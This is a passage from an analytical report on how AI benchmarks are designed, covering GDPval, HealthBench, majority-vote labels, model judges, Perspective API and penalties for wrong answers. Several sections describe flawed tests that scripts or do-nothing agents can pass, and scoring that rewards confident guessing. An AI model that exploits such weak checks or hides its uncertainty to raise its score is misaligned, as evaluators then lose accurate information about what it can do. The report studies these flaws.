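- The human who uses the system: Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite research in which making an AI system more accurate on its own could make it less useful to a team, because people found it harder to predict.

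### Whose world the questions describe

Kraft and colleagues examined who creates popular question-answering benchmarks and whether the questions represent different groups of people. They chose 20 benchmarks by number of citations and another 10 that appeared most often in reports on leading models. Two readers coded each of the 30 papers for details such as how the designers recruited the people who write or label items. For 20 of the datasets, the team also linked the people and places in the questions to Wikidata, a public database, and looked up their gender, occupation, religion and location.

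All the benchmarks that draw on Wikipedia had prominent gender gaps. The passages in one of them, DROP, are all history articles and summaries of National Football League games. Men also appear more often where gender is irrelevant to the question. In CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets that mentioned religion often enough to analyse. Most of the places named were in North America and western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56% of the named locations and the United Kingdom 9%.

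Human annotators worked on 29 of the benchmarks, but 17 of the benchmark papers gave no demographic details about the annotators, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. The few papers that named a country or region mentioned only the United States, Canada or North America. Kraft and colleagues found no paper that gave better social representation as a reason for building its benchmark.

Kraft and colleagues say that the missing information prevented them from testing whether the creators' backgrounds explain the skew in the questions. They also didn't test any models, so they didn't measure how the skew affects scores, but a hypothetical example suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about the United States correctly and 70% of the rest. If 56% of the questions are about the United States, it scores 0.56 × 90 + 0.44 × 70 = 81.2%. If the share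 were 4%, roughly the country's share of the world's population, it would score 70.8%.

A benchmark can reasonably aim for something other than matching the world's population. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its American content may fairly reflect what people type in English. A company with mostly American customers might prefer that sample, while a health ministry in Kenya would not. They disagree about whose questions matter, and presenting the score as a measure of general knowledge hides that disagreement.

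The findings on occupations are less convincing. In GSM8K, the most common occupations for men included several in sport, while those for women tended to be in entertainment. But many of GSM8K's word problems are about invented people like Beth, who bakes cookies. If the software matched such names to real people in Wikidata, the occupations are poor evidence about the problems.

### How wages and GDP choose the work in GDPval

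OpenAI published detailed selection rules for GDPval, which makes it possible to see what each rule leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted earlier evidence about the economic effects of AI than adoption rates or growth figures can give, since technologies like electricity took decades to spread. They chose the tasks in four steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
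2. They ranked the occupations in each sector by total wages, roughly the number of workers multiplied by average pay.
3. They kept the five highest that were "predominantly digital". GPT-4o classified each task that O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs, lists for an occupation. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important ones.
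4. They recruited professionals, with 14 years' experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and calls for a product such as a report or spreadsheet.

This produced 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public.

The rules are based on official statistics, but they also determine whose work counts. Ranking by total wages gives 200,000 people who earn $200,000 the same weight as a million people who earn $40,000. Looking after one's own children or an elderly parent is unpaid and adds nothing to GDP, so these rules could never select it. Much paid care is physical, so the digital threshold would probably exclude it. Even in occupations that qualified, GDPval covers only work that produces a computer file. For example, a nursing professional on the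 project praised the tasks for requiring close attention to the physician's words, clinical accuracy and professional formatting, which are all part of nursing paperwork.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call GDPval a "limited, initial cut" and say that it excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. This rules out long collaborations, such as months of work with a client whose wishes keep changing. They also say that GDPval covers a majority of work activities, which is true only when work is described in broad categories. The public tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, or 63%, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%.

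Leaving out the conversation makes the work easier for a model. In a separate experiment, the team shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context, which a human professional could have asked the client for.

The estimated savings depend heavily on which steps the designers count. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the expert's time without AI and w is the model's win rate against human work. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than the expert, and its win rate was 0.39. The expected time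 is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times faster with the model. The same calculation for money gives an expected cost of $307 per task, compared with $361 without AI, a saving of $54.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that this ignores catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers to be catastrophic, or 0.03 × 0.61 ≈ 1.8% of all its answers. If reviewers missed all of these, an average cost of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving. If they missed one in ten, the average cost would have to be about $30,000. The employer would keep the savings even though patients or customers could bear much of the harm.

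In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have passed 50%, and the most prominent current ranking no longer uses human work as its reference point. That ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, adapts OpenAI's tasks. In late 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

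Elo ratings come from chess and express how often one competitor should beat another. On the usual scale, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>). Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. Opus 5.5 leads it by 266 points, which would mean that Opus wins about 82% of their comparisons. A higher Elo rating means that a model does better against other models, but doesn't show how it compares with an experienced accountant or nurse.

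OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports results on other professional benchmarks, such as AutomationBench and BenchCAD, but not on GDPval. Several newer tests are harder. GDP.pdf consists of questions about 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 33.2%. AA-Briefcase and APEX-Agents test longer projects that involve several documents or applications. These newer tests cover longer or harder office work, but they don't add care or manual labour.

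### What a task requires and what the score checks

The score on a realistic task can still cover only part of the work. Hua and colleagues propose that designers record the activity a benchmark represents, the setting in which it tests that activity, the product that the next person or system needs, and the properties of that product that the score checks.

Hua and colleagues' clearest example comes from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The activity is carrying out a procedure and keeping records. The setting gives the model a file of users, login details and a simulated storage service. The required product is the uploaded data and the script that uploads it. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original. Hua and colleagues tried three faulty scripts. One uploaded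 five dummy users, one uploaded only the first row and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed every test, but adding a single check caught them.

They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which a model could alter data from the source and still pass. In one, the model has to archive records from a customer support system. A script passed all 14 tests by uploading a file with only column headings and reporting zero archived records, without ever contacting the system. The team ran scripts to confirm the fault in only two of the 13 tasks and judged the others from the test code. This is probably good enough, since a second author coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25.

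Hua and colleagues apply the same method to a GDPval task in which the model plays a federal grant manager and creates a tool for assessing the risks of grant applicants. The public scoring guide covers headings, topics and citations, but not whether the tool works for every type of applicant. The prompt requires this, so Hua and colleagues call the omission an evaluation gap. They call the absence of a record of who approved the tool a scope boundary, because a real agency would need one but neither the prompt nor OpenAI's claims mention it. The score can still support OpenAI's claim about the quality of the document, but not a claim that the model can manage grants.

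This distinction helps designers decide whether to add a check or narrow a claim. However, it makes the designers' own claim the standard for what is missing, so they can turn a gap into a scope boundary by claiming less, even if everyone else keeps reading the score as before. Some claims are also ambiguous. OpenAI says that GDPval measures "economically valuable" tasks. Leaving out unpaid care is a scope boundary if this means tasks that add to GDP, but a gap if it means tasks that the economy depends on. Choosing between these meanings is a value choice that the four-part record can't settle.

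### Testing people together with AI

GDPval tests AI systems against human professionals. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should more often test people and AI systems solving tasks together, in what they call centaur evaluations. Designers of these evaluations have to specify who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result.

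The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project website, *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the result as Y = f(K, L), where Y is performance, K is the model's budget of tokens or computing power, and L is minutes of human time. Researchers can then compare the person alone, f(0, L), the model alone, f(K, 0), and the team, f(K, L). For example, people might score 60 alone, while model A scores 80 alone and 82 with a person, and model B scores 70 alone and 88 with a person. A solo benchmark would rank A first, but a centaur evaluation, which scores the team, would rank B first.

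Developers who want to top the solo ranking have a reason to build systems that work without human help. The team ranking rewards a system that asks good questions, says when it is unsure and explains its answers so that a person can check them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the dominance of solo tests steers AI development towards replacing workers, and that solo scores leave out harms such as lost jobs and lower wages. This is plausible, but they give little direct evidence of how much benchmarks contribute to replacing workers, and employers would want to save on wages even without leaderboards.

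The validity argument is stronger because it applies even if one has no view about jobs. Kulveit and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that classifies 52% of tasks done with its models as augmenting a person's work, so testing a model alone leaves out a common way of using AI. They also describe a study by Chen and Chan suggesting that the form of collaboration matters. In creative work, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model gave feedback on their writing, while experts did worse when the model did most of the writing. A solo benchmark would give the model the same score in both cases.

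Designers of centaur evaluations, which test people and AI systems working together, still have to decide which outcomes to measure. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from the labour market, cites research suggesting that letting people give feedback to a system can reduce their trust in it even when its accuracy improves. A ranking of systems by accuracy could therefore differ from a ranking by trust.

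The obvious objection to testing models with human participants is that it takes a lot of time and money. Researchers need ethical approval and have to recruit participants, whose differences in skill and motivation make the results noisy. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level. With a separate group for each model, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/5)² ≈ 251 people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest designs in which the same person works under both conditions. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.75, about 63 people would be enough in total. But if every task took 404 minutes, the average for an unaided expert in GDPval's public set, those 63 people would still need about 850 hours between them to do two tasks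 each, and researchers would have to repeat much of this work for each new model.

Kulveit and colleagues want to keep solo tests, which they consider essential for systems such as self-driving cars. They propose cheap solo tests for initial screening, simulated people for developing a system, and real people for systems close to release. Simulated people would be much cheaper than real ones, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotions, cognitive biases and the diversity of real users. Relying on them would repeat the omission that centaur evaluations are meant to correct. The proposal also needs more practical testing, since Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, according to their website.

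The choice of design becomes harder to avoid as models improve. If a model scores 90 alone and 85 with a person, a centaur evaluation records the person's involvement as a five-point loss. An employer might conclude that the model should work alone, while a professional body might accept the loss so that people keep their skills and can take responsibility for the result. A tenant who needs a legal letter but can't judge a draft might reasonably prefer the model that works best without help.

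## Deciding which answers count as good

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good legal letter. The judge could be a panel of tenants, a lawyer with a checklist, a program that checks whether the letter cites the right statute, or another AI model. The judge produces the answer key, which is the set of labels, reference answers, tests or rubrics used to determine which outputs count as good. Researchers often call it ground truth, although people wrote it and could have written it differently.

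| Source of the answer key | Whose judgement decides | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator votes | The majority of the people hired to label outputs | Minorities with a consistent view lose every vote |
| Expert rubrics | The specialists who write and weight the criteria | Experts disagree, and may not share the priorities of the people they serve |
| Executable tests | The programmer who writes the tests | Wrong outputs pass if no test looks for the fault, and correct ones fail if they take an unexpected form |
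| Model judges | The judge's developer and the author of the grading instructions | The judge makes the same mistake every time, so its errors look like consistency |

### Outvoting a minority

Many safety benchmarks treat the label chosen by the majority of annotators as correct. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, criticises a well-known example, the ETHICS benchmark. Its designers present it as a measure of shared human values, but they used crowdworkers and took scenarios from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". They put these details mainly in an appendix.

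Majority voting works well when annotators disagree out of carelessness, because random slips tend to cancel out, but badly when a minority disagrees for a reason. Suppose a designer has 1,000 chatbot outputs and picks three annotators at random for each one, from a large pool in which 10% belong to a minority group. Everyone in the group considers the same 200 outputs harmful, perhaps because they contain an insult that outsiders don't recognise, and nobody else considers any output harmful. Each of the 200 is labelled "harmful" only if at least two of its three annotators belong to the group, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The answer key therefore marks about 6 of them as harmful and the other 194 as harmless. A safety filter that flags exactly those 200 outputs would score 80.6%, while a filter that flags nothing would score 99.4%.

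Hiring more annotators makes this worse. With 15 per output, the group's chance of having a majority falls to about 3 in 100,000. The labels become more reliable, since another 15 annotators would almost always produce the same ones, but the answer key no longer reflects the minority's view.

One remedy is to keep every annotator's label. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by many annotators of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. Researchers can see from the individual ratings which groups disagree. They couldn't tell this from a percentage alone, because the 10% of annotators who call an output harmful could be everyone in one group or a random tenth who misread the question.

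Researchers have since made the same case in medicine, where people more often expect one right answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, recommend keeping the full distribution of physicians' labels, so that a benchmark can distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians support. They also cite Kopanichuk and colleagues, who compare a model with several experts and find that the experts often differ more from each other than from the model. Majority voting is still common. For *ClinAlign* (2026), a project on training models with clinicians' preferences, three physicians chose between candidate answers to medical questions. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases, and the designers settled the rest by majority.

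Designers who keep the disagreement between annotators still have to decide how to use it. A group that considered every mention of gay people harmful would also be a consistent minority, but few designers would want a filter to follow its labels. Choosing which minorities to follow requires a reason beyond consistency, such as who would suffer the harm, and this is a value choice.

### A profile in place of a verdict

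Johnson proposes measuring how closely a model's answers resemble those of people in each country, instead of declaring any set of values correct. The World Values Benchmark does this by comparing the model's answers with those in the World Values Survey, which questioned 153,716 people in 80 countries between 2017 and 2021. Johnson wants policymakers, social scientists and affected communities to decide whether the resulting profile suits a particular use.

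Johnson writes 6 to 20 versions of each survey question, records the probability that the model gives to each answer, and averages across the versions to reduce the effect of wording. Models also tend to favour phrases like "very important" whatever the question, so Johnson divides each probability by the model's general preference for that phrase and rescales the results to 100%. Johnson mainly measures the model's distance from a country with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the share of people who chose answer x and Q(x) is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

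This measure suits the problem of lost minorities because it heavily penalises a model that gives an unpopular answer almost no probability. In France, 12% of respondents said that abortion is always justifiable, but Google's PaLM-540B gave that answer a probability of only 0.5%. This adds 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.005) ≈ 0.38 to the divergence. The same 11.5-point gap on a popular answer, say 60% against 48.5%, would add only 0.13.

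Johnson tested models from 2022, which are now very old. PaLM was closest to the United States on abortion and belief in hell, but it landed near Spain and Luxembourg when Johnson combined ten questions to place it on the survey's map of world cultures. Its position also depended heavily on the method. PaLM-540B's coordinate on the axis from traditional to secular values was 0.35 with one wording per question, 0.60 with several and 0.78 after the correction for favourite phrases. In one passage, Johnson says this correction also inserts the survey's own answer frequencies, which would pull the model's answers towards those of the people it is being compared with.

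A profile therefore still depends on its designer's choices, even though it doesn't judge which values are right. It is most useful for questions on which societies differ, such as abortion. If a model helps a user poison someone, the buyer needs a judgment of that behavior, and knowing which country the model resembles doesn't provide one. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which public interfaces often don't provide.

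### HealthBench and the judgement of physicians

Designers of medical benchmarks usually let experts decide which answers are good. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed the criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese alternative to HealthBench. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of those criteria's points divided by the maximum possible.

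The number of points given to each criterion can greatly change how answers compare. For a user with chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for a clear explanation. An answer that only says to call an ambulance would score 50%, and so would one that meets the other two criteria but never mentions an ambulance. If a physician gave those two criteria only 2 points each, the scores would be about 71% and 29%. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one element above another.

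OpenAI checked its model judge against physicians. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analyse, 186 of the physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right and R (recall) is the share of actual positives that it finds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians judged against one another.

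GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, but this is a fairly low standard, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians had given a judgement, so most disagreements had no majority view for GPT-4.1 to match. The check also covered only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. It is much weaker evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote, each for a single conversation.

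Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Clearer conversations would help, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that ambiguity and missing information explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

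Patients have no role in OpenAI's account of how it defines a good answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who review responses, identify failures and explain what ideal behaviour would be. Their feedback becomes the criteria, and they had reviewed over 700,000 responses by June 2026. Liu and Liu report that even the patients' side of HealthBench's conversations is mostly synthetic, and that 85% of the conversations were in English.

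Some evidence suggests that patients would choose differently. In *ClinAlign*, physicians agreed with each other more than with the ordinary users who had originally compared the same answers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had patients and clinicians rate the same conversations, and on shared criteria the clinicians tended to be more positive. Patients were more often neutral about the system's honesty and whether it would keep their information confidential. Physicians know more than patients about whether a dose is safe, but they have no special authority on how much risk a worried person wants to accept, which partly determines whether an answer should send that person to an expensive emergency department.

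In later versions, experts still decide which answers count as good. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, tests answers to clinicians' own requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, which *InclusionMed* (2026) notes can influence automated grading. It is odd that physicians do so badly on criteria written by physicians. The models' answers may simply be better, or the rubrics may reward thoroughness that most physicians consider unnecessary. In a later OpenAI test, a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by physicians, which supports the first explanation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems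 that talk to patients, includes empathy and patients' preferences in its 102 criteria, but describes the criteria as clinician-reviewed.

Others want to rely less on expert opinion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and other documents, so that anyone can check its basis. In *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), Kaul and Khurshid go further. They want benchmarks to use data on what happened to real patients after treatment, because they argue that when human opinion is the ground truth, it is hard to recognise a model that is better than any expert.

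Both proposals would improve the factual criteria, but many criteria aren't factual. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the requirements in HealthBench's recurring criteria. By majority vote, the models labeled about 70% of them normative, though they agreed only moderately. Even when outcome data show which drug prolongs life, deciding how many months a patient should give up to avoid its side effects requires a value judgment.

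### Tests and model judges

Executable tests also depend on judgement, because a programmer decides what they check, even though a computer runs them and gives the same verdict every time. A review of ten agent benchmarks, cited in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of them. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged and the test checks only the booking. Tests can also reject good work, as faulty ones in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified have done.

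Model judges can handle answers that no programmer anticipated, and researchers often ask how closely their grades match people's. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an experiment that compared several graders with human annotators using Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching an output for an expected string scored 0.049, a panel of three models 0.432, and a single GPT-4o-mini judge 0.567. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.835. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, perhaps because a panel can include weaker judges or ones that share a mistake.

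Readers often can't make this comparison. *Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 of which (47%) report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The sample isn't random, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole field, but the 26 include influential benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Good average agreement can also hide unequal treatment. In a study of 60 language varieties, the judges' agreement with humans about toxicity differed systematically between dialects.

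The survey itself tested model judges by having three models and the author code all 55 papers. They agreed more on which agreement statistic a paper reported (0.834 on Krippendorff's α, another measure that corrects for chance) than on whether the statistic suited the study (0.536). The models also had to quote the sentence behind each code, and 8–10% of these quotations were not in the paper. Judges appear much more dependable when the answer is stated in the text than when they have to supply part of the standard themselves, as they do for most questions about harm or helpfulness.

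Changing the judge can change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, with another judge and found that scores shifted by different amounts for different types of criterion. No single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable, so the paper compares models only when the same judge has graded them.

### How Perspective API became the standard

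For almost a decade, much of the research on toxic language relied on Perspective API, an automated judge that its users did not control. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It launched in 2017 and closes on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussions, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques.

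Researchers had understandable reasons to adopt Perspective. Online abuse was rising in 2017, and Germany had just passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Perspective was free, returned scores in a tenth of a second, accepted raw text and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw documented it better than most companies do such products, and it outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech, although they all did poorly. Google's name and the New York Times's use of it gave it credibility. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models continue the openings of sentences with toxic text, made Perspective's score part of the definition of a safe model. Once RealToxicityPrompts and other benchmarks, such as HELM, had built it in, anyone who wanted to compare results with earlier work had a reason to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective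 became the standard without necessarily being the most valid tool.

### What the toxicity score measured

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The second part is a prediction about behaviour that is often wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. Insults drive some readers away but keep others engaged, so the effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

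The labels used to train the model did not follow this definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the annotation instructions counted a comment as toxic if it was either. Annotators could therefore label a crude joke that amuses everyone or a polite remark that ends a conversation as toxic, though neither meets the definition.

Perspective also scores text without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so it can't distinguish a slur from the same word used affectionately within the group it targets. Studies found that it often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and African-American English. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were, so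 outsiders could measure these disparities but not trace their cause.

Toxicity scores are hard to interpret. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of people would call a comment toxic. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real discussions. Researchers also often chose their own cut-off without reporting it.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes. Slurs and coded language change, so it had good reason to update the model, but the updates changed published results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version in 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the same outputs also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity benchmark. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat either measurement.

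Researchers added errors of their own by using the toxicity score to measure other things. On tweets by members of Congress, its F1 for detecting political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any cut-off. A classifier with that F1 might find only a third of the uncivil tweets and be wrong about two thirds of those it flags. Jigsaw did not design the score for this, so the fault lies mainly with the researchers who treated toxicity and incivility as the same construct.

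Perspective may look worse than its competitors partly because Jigsaw was more open about it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that nobody has comparable evidence about closed tools.

### One tool at both ends

The most serious problem arises when developers use the same tool to filter a model's training data and to grade the model. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 30% of harmless sentences in African-American English as toxic and makes no other mistakes. Developer A removes everything the tool flags from its training data, and its model ends up writing 1% of its sentences in that dialect. Developer B doesn't filter, and its model writes 10% of its sentences in the dialect. Neither model ever writes anything toxic, but the tool flags 0.3% of A's sentences and 3% of B's. A's model therefore looks ten times safer, although it is no safer and is worse at representing how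 some people speak.

Researchers used Perspective's scores to train new classifiers and to develop methods of steering language models, then graded the results with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would get credit for them. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter training data. The evidence for the full loop is mostly qualitative, and Hartmann and colleagues leave measuring its size to later research, but it can occur whenever the filter and the grader share an error. Replacing Perspective with a language model would not remove the problem if the same model also labelled the training data.

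### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues turn these failures into five technical and five governance requirements for any replacement.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Reproducibility | A citable version of the model, data and metric behind each result | Silent retraining |
| T2 Validity | A stated construct, with the conditions under which it applies | Use of toxicity scores for hate speech and incivility |
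| T3 Contextuality | The speaker, target and earlier conversation as inputs | Scoring of isolated text |
| T4 Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Scaling to an artificial dataset |
| T5 Multilinguality | Separate validation for every language | Large gaps between languages |
| G1 Independence | Open-source code, no dependence on a vendor, and separation from the systems under test | Circular evaluation and Google's control |
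| G2 Transparency | Open weights, training data and annotation instructions | Undocumented annotators |
| G3 Legitimacy | A definition written with affected communities that preserves their disagreements | A definition set by Jigsaw |
| G4 Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes | Biases that outsiders could not trace |
| G5 Sustainability | Funding that doesn't depend on one institution | Closure when Jigsaw withdrew |

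According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets even the first two together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Newer tools such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harm as a prompt. This makes the value choice easier to see but leaves it to whoever writes the prompt, and researchers rarely track prompt versions carefully.

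The requirements also depend on one another. A score that reflected overall agreement, as T4 requires, would be about 0.1 for the 200 outputs that the whole minority group considered harmful, and most users would take this to mean the outputs were safe. The score is informative only if it also shows who disagreed, which is part of G3. T3 and G2 are harder to reconcile with privacy because they require more personal data about speakers, targets and annotators. Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text without the texts, partly for privacy reasons. A successor that scored messages in context would also have to process the surrounding conversations, including those of people whom abusers already target.

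## Weighing errors and combining scores

An answer key separates good outputs from bad ones, but the designer must also decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error and how to combine the results into one score. Either decision can change which model ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the labels.

### What a wrong answer costs

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore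 pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but this doesn't fit its own formula.)

Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while model B gets 60 right and 5 wrong and answers "I don't know" to the other 35. A leads on accuracy, 70 to 60. If each wrong answer loses L points, A scores 70 − 30L and B scores 60 − 5L, so B leads once L is more than 10/25 = 0.4. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.4/1.4 ≈ 29%. Anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 29% chance of being right should choose B, and that probably includes most people with a question about their medicine.

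*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

The same paper describes an experiment on how scoring affects developers' choices. The researchers tested a simple method for reducing false answers on four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers then stated the scoring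 rule in each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The method now improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0, where the model never abstained and instead picked the better of its two answers. Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) call a question with a stated scoring rule an open rubric. An open rubric is fair to the models because each can adjust to the stakes, but it doesn't settle what the stakes should be. They say the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but that this varies too much between uses and users to be practical. They therefore accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Such thresholds are reasonable for testing whether a model can adjust its caution,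 but a hospital would still need to know which threshold fits its own work.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4 but doesn't tell the products. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. Withholding the penalty makes the evaluation a worse test of whether a system can follow a rule but a better test of what customers get, because customers rarely state a penalty when they ask a question.

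### Which benchmarks penalise errors

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses a 10-point rubric. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, and notes that the problem gets worse when developers also train on a benchmark. A model trained on GSM8K's answers gets no reward for declining a problem it can't solve.

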